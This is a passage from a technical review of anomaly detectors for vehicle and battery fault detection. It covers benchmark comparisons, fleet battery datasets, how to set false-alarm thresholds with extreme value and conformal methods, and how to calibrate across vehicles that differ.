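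Özer and colleagues then removed or simplified components one at a time to see what each contributes. In these tests the full model has an AUC-PR of 0.309 on the automotive dataset, and they do not explain why this differs from the 0.532 in the main comparison. A shorter training run or a different split of the data could account for the gap. At 0.309, the full model would rank below five of the ten models it was compared with.

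Removing components changed the figure little by comparison. It fell to 0.254 without the drift path and to 0.275 without the experts. Without the event residual it was 0.303, a difference well within the variation between runs. The evidence that the components help comes from a table whose baseline is 0.22 lower than the headline result, and a safety assessor would have to resolve that discrepancy before using either number.

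STREAM-VAE takes 2.45 milliseconds per window on a laptop. That would be fast enough for about 400 readings a second, and most vehicle signals arrive at 10 to 100 readings a second.

### A real recording and a slower computer

In *ECoLAD*, published in March 2026, the same three engineers ran ten detectors on the single 19-signal recording described earlier. They trained on the first half of its 80,000 time points and tested on the other half. STREAM-VAE is not among the ten. Three methods appear in both papers:

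| Method | Scores by | AUC-PR, injected faults (random about 0.09) | AUC-PR, real recording (random 0.022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Rarity | 0.133 | 0.041 |
| GDN | Forecast error | 0.498 | 0.051 |
| OmniAnomaly, an older VAE | Reconstruction | 0.346 | 0.041 |
| Histogram | Rarity | not tested | 0.064 |
| STREAM-VAE | Reconstruction | 0.532 | not tested |

The histogram, which ignores both time and combinations of signals, scored best on the real recording. Its score of 0.064 is about three times the random score, but it means that about 94 of every 100 flagged points are normal, averaged over thresholds. GDN's score was more than five times the random score on the injected faults but 2.3 times on the real recording.

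The kind of fault probably explains much of this. Injected faults stay within each signal's valid range, so a detector that only looks for rare values has little to find, while models of how signals change over time and relate to each other do well. *ECoLAD* does not describe the anomalies in its recording, which may have been mostly rare single values or too faint for any method to detect well. One recording from one vehicle can't settle which family of methods is better, but it does show that a ranking based on injected faults may not carry over to a real vehicle.

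*ECoLAD* is mainly about speed. It tests each detector at four levels, from full size with a graphics processor or all 14 processor threads available, down to a much smaller version on a single thread, which is often all a vehicle's control unit can spare. TimesNet, a deep network, kept most of its detection quality but dropped from 11,164 windows a second to 1,751. The histogram detector sped up to two million windows a second, because its smaller version has fewer ranges to look up, but its AUC-PR slipped to 0.055.

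Even on one thread, all ten detectors met the reference target of 500 windows a second. That test ran on an Apple laptop, however, and the engineers leave tests on control units to future work. TimesNet would miss the target on a processor 3.5 times slower, while the isolation forest would still meet it on one 16 times slower and the histogram on one 4,000 times slower. Classical methods are not always faster, since GDN processed about six times as many windows a second as the isolation forest. The target is also strict for slow hazards, because a detector that looks for a battery defect growing over days could run on almost any processor.

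### Battery faults across a fleet

Most public evidence on real faults comes from battery data that cars sent to a server. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic fault detection of li-ion battery via dynamical deep learning*, released more than 690,000 charging segments from 347 electric cars of three makes. In 55 of these cars, drivers had reported a problem and engineers had confirmed a battery fault from signs such as lithium plating (metal deposits inside a cell), short range, overheating or odd voltages. Zhang and colleagues deleted the data recorded at or near each failure, so a detector has to find the fault days or more before the failure.

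The DyAD detector is a modified autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder gives a high anomaly score to a healthy battery charged at an unusual current. DyAD's decoder receives the measured current and state of charge (how full the battery is) and reconstructs only the voltage and temperature. An unusual current therefore doesn't raise the score if the battery responds as a healthy one would.

Each car has about 2,000 charging segments, and a faulty car may look normal in most of them. DyAD therefore averages only the largest errors of each car and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a limit. Zhang and colleagues used the training cars to tune the limit and the share of errors to average, so the method needs some examples of faults.

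The reported scores are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty car scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 50%. DyAD reached 88.6%, a plain autoencoder 72.8%, GDN 70.3% and a conventional check on the variation among readings 55.6%.

Zhang and colleagues chose the operating point that minimised expected cost. From reports on 1.2 million electric cars, they estimated that 0.038% to 0.075% have a battery fault. This rate is presumably annual, since they give costs per car per year. A fault costs 1 to 5 million yuan and an inspection 8,000 to 55,000 yuan. At the middle of these ranges, a fleet without a detector loses about 1,695 yuan per car per year. The conventional check reduces this only to 1,690 yuan, while DyAD reduces it to 850.

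The cheapest setting for DyAD detects only about half of the faulty cars. Inspecting 1% of the healthy cars would cost 315 yuan per car per year, so minimizing cost means raising almost no false alarms and accepting the misses. In a fleet of a million cars, about 280 faulty batteries a year would go undetected. An insurer might accept this, but the detection rate is below the 60% at which ISO 26262's lowest coverage class begins.

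Zhang and colleagues also could not say how far ahead DyAD can predict a failure, because it flagged segments throughout the faulty cars' records. The defects may have been there from the start, or the network may have learned some harmless peculiarity of those cars. Without the date each fault began, nobody can compare the detection time with a fault-handling interval.

Later studies have raised detection rates. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Model-constrained deep learning for online fault diagnosis in Li-ion batteries*, built a battery model into the network and tested it on 515 vehicles. They report a true positive rate (the share of faulty cases detected) more than 46.5% higher than that of other methods, at false positive rates between 0 and 20%. The upper end of that range is impractical, because a 20% rate would send 200,000 of every million healthy cars to a workshop. *Multi-grouping-compatible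 frame-level unsupervised fault diagnosis*, from Beihang University, the battery maker CATL and others, describes a VAE that also identifies the faulty cell. On 500 vehicles, its true positive rate was 42.1% to 58.3% higher than that of earlier networks.

### Learning from the faults themselves

With enough labelled faults, an engineer can train a model to recognise them directly. *Prognostics of internal short circuit in lithium-ion batteries* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Delaware and GM, estimates the resistance of a short circuit inside a cell. Resistance has a physical meaning that an anomaly score lacks. At 4 volts, a 2,000-ohm short leaks 2 milliamps, or about 0.05 ampere-hours a day, and a 20-ohm short leaks a hundred times as much.

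The leak slowly lowers the cell's voltage relative to its neighbours. When the gap reaches about 5 millivolts, the pack's balancing circuit drains the healthy cells to match, which narrows the gap that a voltage check would detect. Yao and colleagues therefore use both each cell's voltage at rest and the charge that the balancing circuit has drained from it. They compare each measurement with the median for the cell's module, the group of cells it belongs to.

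One network classifies cells as healthy or faulty using a threshold of 2,000 ohms, and a second estimates the resistance of the faulty cells. On data from more than 10,000 vehicles, the average error on faulty cells was 15%, compared with 50% to 80% for existing formulas, and the first network classified no healthy cells as faulty. This is the strongest fleet result so far, and it suggests that a detector benefits greatly from measuring the right physical quantity.

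Yao and colleagues' method has two safety weaknesses. If the first network classifies a faulty cell as healthy, the cell gets a standard healthy value and the second network never examines it. They also concede that errors persist at low resistances, where shorts leak the most current.

*Cross-modal topology decodes battery faults from sparse voltage snapshots* (Li, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses better fault labels than most studies, because engineers recalled cars with fault logs, tested the battery packs and took some of them apart. The study covers 99 cars and four faults: uneven cells, self-discharge, lost capacity and internal short circuits. Each sample records one cell's voltage every ten seconds for 500 seconds from the end of charging, giving 50 readings. The model subtracts the pack's median voltage, turns the result into three images that show how the readings relate to one another,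 and combines them with the original sequence.

The model's accuracy was 0.96, but most samples are healthy, so a model can have high accuracy while missing rare faults, as Li and colleagues warn. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.84 across the classes. The model identified more than 96.2% of internal short circuit samples. In one car, it detected an early fault from a deviation of about 3 millivolts.

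A result like this depends on how the researchers divide the data into training and test sets. Charging segments from the same car resemble each other, so if a car's segments appear in both sets, a network can score well by recognising the car. *BatteryBERT for Realistic Battery Fault Detection Using Point-Masked Signal Modeling* (2025) and *BatteryAgent* (2025) use Zhang and colleagues' 347 cars and avoid this problem by keeping all of each car's segments in one set. Outsiders can't do the same with Li and colleagues' public data because it has no vehicle identifiers.

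### How many real faults there are to learn from

A dataset can contain many charging segments but few examples of faults. Zhang and colleagues' 690,000 segments include data from only 55 faulty cars. In *Public Battery Field Data*, Masse (2026) collected 37 public datasets from batteries in everyday use and counted 957 faults in 840 batteries. More than half of those batteries are lead-acid units from solar home systems. Masse's passenger-car counts total 236 faulty vehicles. Manufacturers certainly hold more fault data privately, but a team without access to it has barely enough faults to test a claim of 99% coverage, even if all 236 had the same defect.

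Cao and colleagues name thermal runaway (a cell overheating uncontrollably), electrolyte leakage, internal short circuits and excessive ageing as faults, but Masse found that their released data mark a car only as faulty or not. Zhang and colleagues' data also do not specify what was wrong with each abnormal car. A detector could score well on such labels by finding cars with short range, but that score would not measure its ability to predict fires.

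Faulty cars are also far more common in these datasets than in a real fleet. In Li and colleagues' study, 87 of the 99 cars had a fault, though only 23 had an internal short circuit. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 16% of the cars were faulty, hundreds of times the rate they estimate for cars on the road.

Larger datasets exist, but they contain less information about each battery. *SynForceNet* (2026) describes a warning system based on 21,175 charging sequences from 10,154 vehicles at 30 public charging stations. That is about two sequences per vehicle, too few to follow a defect as it grows. Masse examined a public release of records from 30 such stations and excluded its 5,680 faulty sessions from the count. The release's labels mix reported battery faults with cases where the station cut the power because of high temperature, and nothing links a session to a particular battery.

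In *Realistic multi-fault diagnostics of millions-scale Li-ion batteries with rapid unsupervised learning*, Xie, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on more than 128,000 battery-swap devices, not cars. It classified 97.33% of the devices correctly, and laboratory tests on recalled batteries confirmed some of the faults. But if one device in a thousand were faulty, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9% of them correctly.

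Generating faults is one way around the shortage. The benchmark in *Battery Fault* combines operating data from 1,000 electric cars with output from a generative model constrained by known fault mechanisms. It labels self-discharge, high resistance and low capacity at three levels of severity. This gives researchers plenty of examples, but as with Özer and colleagues' injected faults, their realism is limited by engineers' understanding of how batteries fail.

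Combining the public datasets can count the same car twice. Masse found 49 cars, 16 of them faulty, that appear in two datasets under different numbers. A detector trained on one of these datasets and tested on the other would be tested partly on cars from its training data.

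## Setting the alarm threshold and the false-alarm budget

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. Choosing the threshold with the best benchmark score does not limit the number of false alarms. It is safer to start with a false-alarm budget, the number of false alarms that the people and systems receiving them can handle.

### What the budget has to cover

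The evidence on how drivers react to false alarms is old. Lerner, Dekker and colleagues (1996), in *Inappropriate Alarm Rates and Driver Annoyance*, a study for NHTSA, fitted equipment to the private cars of 15 drivers for nine weeks and sounded alarms at random times. Four needless tones an hour, or one needless voice message an hour, annoyed the drivers so much that the researchers judged both rates unacceptable. One needless tone an hour or fewer seemed potentially reasonable. Those drivers could ignore a needless tone, but a battery alarm may ask the owner to park outside and visit a dealer, and few owners would do that every month for a healthy car.

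A workshop can set its false-alarm budget by comparing costs. A dataset of Scania truck failures in the UCI Machine Learning Repository assigns a cost of 10 to a needless workshop check and 500 to missing a faulty truck. At those costs, it pays to check any truck whose chance of a fault exceeds 10/510, or about 2%, so the workshop could accept 50 needless checks for each faulty truck it finds. *Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning for Scania Component X* describes a detector whose threshold comes from a similar cost table. The method is harder to apply when a missed fault can injure someone, because the threshold then depends on the price the engineer puts on the injury.

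If an alarm can cut drive power in fast traffic, a false alarm is itself a hazard, rated ASIL B in the earlier example. ISO 26262 recommends keeping the rate of random hardware failures that violate an ASIL B safety goal below 10⁻⁷ per hour. A false alarm from working hardware isn't a random hardware failure, but the figure gives a sense of scale.

Suppose a detector produces one score per second and a car drives one hour a day, which gives 3,600 scores a day. If each score from a healthy car has a 10⁻⁴ probability of passing the threshold, the car averages 0.36 false alarms a day and a fleet of 300,000 averages 108,000. An average of one false alarm per car in ten years requires a probability per score of 1/(3,600 × 3,650), or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁸.

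| False alarms per car | Probability per score | False alarms in a fleet of 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 a day | 10⁻⁴ | 108,000 a day |
| One in eight hours of driving | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 37,500 a day |
| One in ten years | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 82 a day |
| One in 10⁷ hours of driving | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 11 a year |

Even the ten-year budget sends 30,000 healthy cars a year to the workshop.

### Overlapping windows and alarm episodes

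These counts treat scores as independent, but neighbouring scores share most of their data. Özer and colleagues evaluate STREAM-VAE with a 100-reading window that moves forward one reading at a time, so adjacent windows share 99 readings. A sudden press of the pedal stays in the window for 100 scores and can push dozens of them over the threshold, while the driver sees a single alarm. If each disturbance produces 50 consecutive high scores, 0.36 high scores a day amount to one alarm every 139 days.

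In *Subsystem-oriented condition monitoring for connected vehicles using unlabelled data*, Puttero, Verna and colleagues (2026) applied a battery indicator to electric-car telemetry with one reading every 15 minutes. The indicator was in alarm 4.07% of the time, or about 3.9 readings a day, but these readings formed only 0.46 episodes a day, each about two hours long. The data have no fault labels, so nobody can tell how many of the episodes were false.

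An engineer should state the false-alarm budget in episodes and count episodes on healthy recordings. Overlapping windows also carry less information, so 10,000 of them reveal much less about rare scores than 10,000 separate ones.

### Setting a threshold beyond the recorded scores

The simplest rule, which *FourStat* (2026) calls static thresholding, sets the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the average healthy score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 5.25 standard deviations give the ten-year probability of 7.6 × 10⁻⁸. If they follow an exponential distribution, the same rule gives 1.9 × 10⁻³, or about seven scores above the threshold a day. The calculated probability therefore depends heavily on which distribution the engineer assumes.

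An empirical quantile avoids that assumption because the engineer reads the threshold off the recorded healthy scores, as in the truck's 95% rule. For a target of 10⁻⁴, 100,000 scores leave ten above the threshold, enough for a rough estimate. For 7.6 × 10⁻⁸, the engineer would need 13 million scores, or 3,650 hours of healthy driving, to expect one above the threshold.

Peaks-over-threshold fills the gap by extrapolating. Statisticians developed the underlying theory after the North Sea flood of 1953 to decide how high to build dikes, according to Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*. The method fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which the highest scores exceed a lower, initial threshold. The alarm threshold *z* is then

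*z* = *t* + (*σ*/*γ*) × [(*qn*/*N*)^(−*γ*) − 1]

- *t* is the initial threshold, which Siffer and colleagues set so that 2% of scores exceed it
- *n* is the number of healthy scores, and *N* is the number of them above *t*
- *q* is the target probability that a healthy score exceeds *z*
- *σ* is the scale, which says how far scores typically go beyond *t*
- *γ* is the shape, which says how slowly high scores become rarer: below zero the scores have an upper limit, at zero they thin out exponentially, and above zero they thin out more slowly

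When *γ* = 0, the formula becomes *t* + *σ* ln(*N*/*qn*). Suppose 200 of 10,000 healthy scores exceed an initial threshold of 3.0, and the scale *σ* is 0.5.

| Shape *γ* | Threshold for 10⁻⁴ | Threshold for 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| 0 | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 15.4 |
| 0.2 | 7.7 | 30.8 |

The standard error of the shape parameter *γ* is about (1 + *γ*)/√*N*, or 0.07 here, so the data can hardly distinguish the first three rows. This matters little for 10⁻⁴, but it matters for the ten-year budget. If the true *γ* is 0.1, a threshold of 9.2 gives about 80 times the intended rate, or a high score every six or seven weeks. If the true *γ* is 0, a threshold of 15.4 misses every fault that scores between 9.2 and 15.4, even though 9.2 would have met the budget.

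Siffer and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 values from a normal distribution, with a target exceedance probability of 10⁻³, and the estimated threshold came close to the true one. This is an easy case because the values are independent and about 15 of them lie beyond the threshold. The paper leaves dependent data to future work. Their version also updates its fit in service, using high scores that stay below the alarm threshold. On a vehicle, a slowly growing defect could therefore raise the threshold enough to keep its own scores below it.

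Özer and colleagues avoid that problem by fitting their threshold once and then fixing it. They set *q* = 10⁻³ and *p* = 10⁻⁴ without defining either symbol. Their *q* is probably the share of scores above the initial threshold, and their *p* is probably the target, which the formula above calls *q*. They hold out 30% of their 36,426 normal automotive records. If each of the remaining 25,500 records had one score, about 25 scores would exceed the initial threshold, and the standard error of the shape parameter would be about 0.2. But they train on windows that move ten readings at a time, and if they also fit the threshold on those windows, only two or three scores would exceed the initial threshold. By comparison, *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) uses the top 2% of scores and requires at least 30 above the initial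 threshold.

As safeguards, Özer and colleagues choose model settings partly to keep the shape parameter from rising above zero, and they fall back on the empirical quantile when too few scores are available. With 2,550 windows, however, a 10⁻⁴ quantile lies beyond the highest score. Their target is also loose for a vehicle, because at ten scores a second it allows 3.6 high scores per hour of driving.

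A stricter false-alarm target would leave few detections. Özer and colleagues report that STREAM-VAE finds 11% of faulty records at a false-positive rate of 1%. This is close to 11.2%, the most that any detector could find by flagging the 1% of all records with the highest anomaly scores, so they may have measured detection at that cutoff instead. Either way, a threshold that flags one healthy record in 10,000 would find at most about 11% of the faulty ones. A fault that lasts for many records could still trigger an alarm on one of them.

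### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction assumes nothing about the shape of the scores. The engineer sets aside *n* healthy calibration scores that played no part in training and gives each new score a p-value:

p-value = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one + 1) / (*n* + 1)

The detector raises an alarm when the p-value is at most a chosen level *α*. With 999 calibration scores and an *α* of 0.01, it raises an alarm if at most nine of them are at least as high as the new score. A healthy score then triggers an alarm with probability at most *α*, whatever the model, as Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*. This holds because a healthy new score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000.

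This reasoning requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration data and new healthy data could be swapped without changing any probabilities. Consecutive readings are not exchangeable because each resembles its neighbours. Using only the highest score from each drive helps, but winter and summer drives are still not exchangeable. The guarantee also fails on a vehicle whose healthy scores differ from the calibration scores, and weighted methods for shifted data correct this only when the two datasets overlap.

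With *n* calibration scores, no p-value can be lower than 1/(*n* + 1). If *α* is lower than that, the threshold becomes infinite, as Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) point out in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*. The detector then never raises an alarm, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. A target of 10⁻⁴ needs 9,999 calibration scores, and the ten-year budget needs about 13 million.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 9,999 scores and a target of 10⁻⁴, the real rate is at least three times the target in one set out of twenty. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to search for a stricter level that keeps the rate below the target with a stated confidence. At 90% confidence, meeting the ten-year budget would take at least 30 million scores, or 8,400 hours of driving.

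Pasche and colleagues need less data because they fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the calibration scores. The fitted threshold can be too low, so they use the upper end of its confidence interval. The interval's chance of error must also fit within the target. If it takes up half of the ten-year target, the interval may be wrong only once in 26 million times, which is hard to establish from a small dataset. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that the method reaches its intended rate only in the limit of large samples and under certain assumptions.

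A manufacturer could avoid extrapolating by pooling data across its fleet. A fleet of 300,000 cars that each drive an hour a day records 3,650 hours in under twenty minutes, but pooling works only if one car's healthy scores can stand in for another's. Undetected faults in the pooled data could also push the threshold too high. If one car in 2,000 is defective and one in 1,000 of its scores is very high, those scores make up 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the total, more than six times the ten-year target. A threshold set from the pooled data would then lie above most of the scores it was meant to catch.

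### How many flagged packs are defective

A detector can stay within its false-alarm budget even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose 1% of battery packs are defective, and over a year the detector flags 90% of the defective packs and 1% of the healthy ones. Out of 10,000 packs, it flags 90 of the 100 defective ones and 99 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so 90 of the 189 flagged packs, or about 48%, are defective.

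Real defects are rarer. At a rate of 0.05%, which is within the range Zhang and colleagues estimated for electric cars, a million packs would include 500 defective ones. The same detector would flag 450 of them along with 9,995 healthy packs, so only about one flagged pack in 23 would be defective. On the Scania cost figures, the checks would still save money, but a driver who learned these odds would have good reason to ignore the message. For half the flagged packs to be defective, the detector could flag no more than 0.045% of the healthy ones.

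A server that scores the whole fleet every night can limit the share of its alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all *m* cars, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most *αk*/*m*, and flags the *k* cars with the smallest p-values. If the p-values are valid and the cars are independent, at most a fraction *α* of the flagged cars are healthy on average.

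This too requires a lot of calibration data, as Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) show in *Beyond Validity*. In their example, with 1,000 calibration scores, 1,000 test cases and an *α* of 0.1, the procedure flags either no cases or at least ten. If only five cases are real anomalies, even a perfect model finds just 3% of them on average. At the same *α*, flagging 30 cars with detectable defects out of 300,000 requires about 100,000 calibration scores.

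The procedure suits maintenance better than safety. Hennhöfer and Preisach found that the decision on one case depends on the rest of the batch, so it can change even when the case's own score and p-value stay the same. A defective pack could trigger an alarm on a night when many others are faulty but not on a night when few are.

### Persistence rules and staged alarms

A persistence rule raises an alarm only if the anomaly lasts or returns. US rules for on-board diagnostics, the system behind the engine warning light, include one for most faults, according to TransportPolicy's *US: On Board Diagnostics*. When the system first detects a malfunction, it stores a pending code and leaves the light off. If it detects the malfunction again in the next driving cycle in which it checks that part, it turns on the light. Otherwise it erases the code. An older section of California's regulation, published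 by Justia, requires the light to come on by the end of that next cycle.

Requiring detections in two consecutive cycles before raising an alarm reduces false alarms much less when false detections share a cause, as they often do. Suppose a healthy car has a 1% chance of a false detection in each cycle. If the cycles are independent, the chance of two in a row is 0.01%. If a trailer or a heatwave makes the next cycle 30% likely to repeat the error, the chance is 0.3%, only about three times lower than the chance of a single false detection. Requiring several high scores in a row from overlapping windows helps even less, since a single disturbance can produce all of them.

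The rule also delays real alarms. A detector that catches a fault in a share *d* of drives needs 1/*d* drives on average to catch it once and (1 + *d*)/*d*² to catch it twice in a row. At 90%, the average wait grows from 1.1 drives to 2.3. For an intermittent fault that shows in half the drives, it grows from two to six. At one drive a day, that wait would last the full six days that the defective cell in the earlier battery example takes to become dangerous.

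Puttero and colleagues add a second rule, hysteresis. An alarm starts when a subsystem's indicator stays below a critical level for a set number of readings, and it ends only when the indicator rises above a higher level. This keeps the alarm from repeatedly switching on and off. They consider the resulting 0.39 to 0.51 alarm episodes a day per subsystem manageable. Across the four subsystems, that is about 1.8 a day per car. One technician could handle that for a few cars, but a fleet of 300,000 would produce 549,000 a day.

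A conformal martingale, which Hennhöfer and colleagues also describe, accumulates evidence instead of counting repeats. One version starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p for each new p-value p. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the total by 2.2, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are valid, a healthy car's total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the false-alarm budget covers the car's whole life. A fault that produces a p-value of 0.05 every night would raise the total from 1 to 100 in six nights. But the total usually shrinks while the car is healthy, so after 100 ordinary nights the same fault would need about 30 nights. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software offers a version that restarts the total to reduce this delay.

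Staged alarms give each action its own false-alarm budget. In an invented example with the million packs above, a flag triggers only a temporary charge cap and a closer test of each cell's resting voltage over three nights. If the test confirms 95% of the flagged defective packs and wrongly confirms 5% of the flagged healthy ones, 428 defective and 500 healthy packs go to the workshop. Nearly half of the packs sent there are defective, while the share of all defective packs found falls only from 90% to 86%. The test adds a three-day delay, but the charge cap applies during that time. The calculation assumes that the flag and the test make independent errors, but a faulty voltage sensor could cause a healthy car to fail both.

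## Calibrating across vehicles that differ

Two healthy cars from the same production line can produce different anomaly scores on the same road. One car's healthy scores therefore often can't be substituted for another's, which limits how far an engineer can pool a fleet's data.

### Why healthy vehicles score differently

Some differences between vehicles arise in manufacturing. Suppose a coolant temperature sensor may read up to 2 degrees high or low, and the temperature in healthy driving has a standard deviation of 4 degrees. A sensor at the edge of its tolerance then shifts every reading by half a standard deviation until it is replaced. Software versions can have a similar effect, since an update that starts the cooling fan at a lower temperature changes the healthy readings of every car that installs it.

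A battery's internal resistance rises over the years as it ages, so its voltage dips further under the same current. Replacing a part can reverse years of ageing within hours. *Self-monitoring for maintenance of vehicle fleets* (Rögnvaldsson, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2017) reports on 19 Swedish city buses followed for almost four years. On some buses the air-pressure signal began to deviate just after a mechanic fitted a new compressor, possibly because it was stronger than the worn ones on the other buses.

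Climate, load and driver can change from one trip to the next. Kotla (2026), in *Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring*, fitted a separate model of wheel slip for each of 19 drivers in the 2023 Italian Grand Prix. The 95th percentile of calibration error ranged from 2.34 to 3.81 across drivers. The cars also differed, so the range can't be attributed to the drivers alone, but a single threshold would have suited few of them.

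### What a small offset does to the alarm rate

Suppose a fleet's healthy scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.72 gives a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁴ per score. A certain fault adds 4 to the score, so a typical car with this fault scores above the threshold 61% of the time. Now suppose one healthy car's scores are 0.5 higher than the fleet's and another's are 0.5 lower, which is the size of the sensor error above.

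| Car | False-alarm probability, threshold 3.72 | Faulty scores caught | False-alarm probability, threshold 3.97 | Faulty scores caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 0.5 higher | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 78% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 70% |
| Typical | 10⁻⁴ | 61% | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 51% |
| Scores 0.5 lower | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 41% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 32% |

If each car is scored once a second and driven for an hour a day, the high-scoring car exceeds the threshold 2.3 times a day and the low-scoring car once in 23 days. Only the owner of the high-scoring car will complain, although the detector is more likely to miss a fault in the low-scoring car.

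The last two columns show the result of pooling equal numbers of the three cars and raising the threshold until the average false-alarm probability is 10⁻⁴ again. The high-scoring cars then produce 87% of the false alarms, and the detector catches only a third of the faulty scores from the low-scoring cars.

The same offset of 0.5 has a larger effect under a stricter false-alarm budget. At 5.25, the threshold for the ten-year budget, it multiplies the false-alarm rate by 13 instead of 6.4. A larger spread also raises the rate. A car with the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.2 has a false-alarm probability of 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ at a threshold of 3.72, higher than that of the car with the offset.

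### Fixed thresholds and the best possible ones

Özer and colleagues measured how much detection depends on the threshold. They report two F1 scores for STREAM-VAE. One uses thresholds they fixed beforehand from normal training data, and the other uses the threshold that scored best when they tried every one on the labelled test data. Both scores count a whole faulty stretch as found if any reading in it raises an alarm.

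| Data | Best threshold chosen afterwards | Threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 28 servers | 0.935 | 0.493 |
| Vehicle data | 0.857 | 0.794 |

Fixed thresholds still lost almost half of the achievable score, although each server had its own threshold and Özer and colleagues adjusted the fitting settings for three groups of servers. The score of 0.493 has a standard deviation of 0.374, presumably mostly from differences between servers, so the detector must have worked well on some and hardly at all on others. STREAM-VAE was the best method on the servers when thresholds were chosen with hindsight, but the old isolation forest was best with fixed thresholds, at 0.552.

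STREAM-VAE's gap is much smaller on the vehicle data, which may reflect the effort Özer and colleagues put into keeping its healthy scores steady. Anomaly Transformer fell from 0.698 to 0.380 on the same data. But the data come from the few days of test drives with injected faults described earlier, and the results are not broken down by vehicle. The figure of 0.794 is therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform on a car in its third winter. Özer and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration may shift across vehicles and environments.

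### Twenty-five trucks of one model

*EngineAD*, published in March 2026, covers real faults and reports results separately for each vehicle. Hojjati and colleagues trained their nine detectors separately on each of the 25 trucks, using 70% of the truck's normal five-minute segments. Where a detector needed a threshold, they applied the 95% rule to that truck's training scores. The F1 of the simplest detector, which measures distance from an average, ranged from 0.21 to 0.93 across the trucks.

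They read this as a sign that engine faults differ greatly between trucks. But F1 also depends on how common faults are in the test data. The test set for each truck contained the other 30% of its normal segments and all of its faulty ones. If *s* is the share of faulty segments, a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of *s*, so

F1 = 2*s* / (1 + *s*)

Flagging every segment gives an F1 of 0.21 when 12% of the segments are faulty and 0.93 when 87% are, so it could reproduce the entire range. A good detector could do the same. One that catches 90% of faulty segments and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones has an F1 of 0.26 if 1% of the segments are faulty and 0.94 if 90% are. Hojjati and colleagues do not report *s*, the share of faulty segments, for any truck.

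Their results suggest that the mix matters. Averaged over the fleet, all nine detectors score 0.64 or 0.65. They all score 0.71 or 0.72 on truck 5 and between 0.49 and 0.52 on truck 3, even though the methods have little in common. The same pattern would appear if some trucks had faults that are hard for any method to find. Telling the two explanations apart would take the detection rate and false-alarm rate for each truck.

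The autoencoder is an exception, scoring 0.39 on truck 25 while the others scored between 0.21 and 0.30. Hojjati and colleagues attribute this to its ability to learn complex patterns. Another possibility is that it flags more segments overall, both healthy and faulty. A network fitted to 2,400 numbers per segment can reproduce its training segments unusually well, which makes the threshold, the 95th percentile of its training scores, too low for new data. That would also explain why it did worst on truck 7, with 0.65 against at least 0.76 for the others. Setting the threshold from healthy segments not used in training would avoid this problem.

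*EngineAD* tests each truck's threshold only on that truck, so it does not show whether that threshold would work on another.

### Five ways to recalibrate

Engineers have several ways to correct for differences between vehicles.

| Remedy | What defines normal | Fault it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Per-vehicle calibration | The vehicle's own past | One already present during calibration |
| Correction for operating mode | What the model expects at this speed, load and temperature | One that changes the operating signals themselves |
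| Comparison with peers | Similar vehicles on the same days | One that most of the fleet shares |
| Partial pooling | A blend of the vehicle's past and the fleet's | One present from new, after enough driving |
| Weighted or adaptive conformal methods | Past scores from similar conditions | One that has entered the past scores |

The 2025 and 2026 tests on vehicles are limited. They include *EngineAD*, the STREAM-VAE study and some small experiments with racing data and bus schedules. None of them both compares two remedies on the same vehicles and checks the alarms against repairs, but the 2017 study of Swedish buses does.

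### Giving each vehicle its own baseline

The simplest remedy is to subtract the vehicle's own average healthy score from each score and divide by its standard deviation. In the Gaussian example, this returns all three cars to 10⁻⁴ and 61%, provided the engineer knows each average exactly.

*Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* (2026) gives an idea of how much separate calibration can help, although it concerns trips on bus lines and not the health of vehicles. The detector scored 22,605 trips, and a single threshold at the 95th percentile produced about 57 alerts a day. On the most disrupted day in the data it flagged 5.7% of trips, barely more than usual, because most alerts went to lines that the model always reconstructed badly. After the researchers rescaled the scores within each line, the detector flagged 29.3% of that day's trips, against 6.1% overall. There are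 no labels to show which of those trips were truly abnormal, but it is a bad sign that the single threshold produced so few extra alerts on the most disrupted day.

A vehicle's own baseline can also go out of date quickly. In the Italian Grand Prix study, Kotla set each driver's threshold at the 95th percentile of errors in the first half of the race data. These thresholds should have flagged about 5% of the second half but flagged 23.4%. A version that tracked the recent variability of the errors flagged 15.3%. Its alarms preceded none of the 14 recorded incidents, all of which were laps that officials deleted because the car left the track limits.

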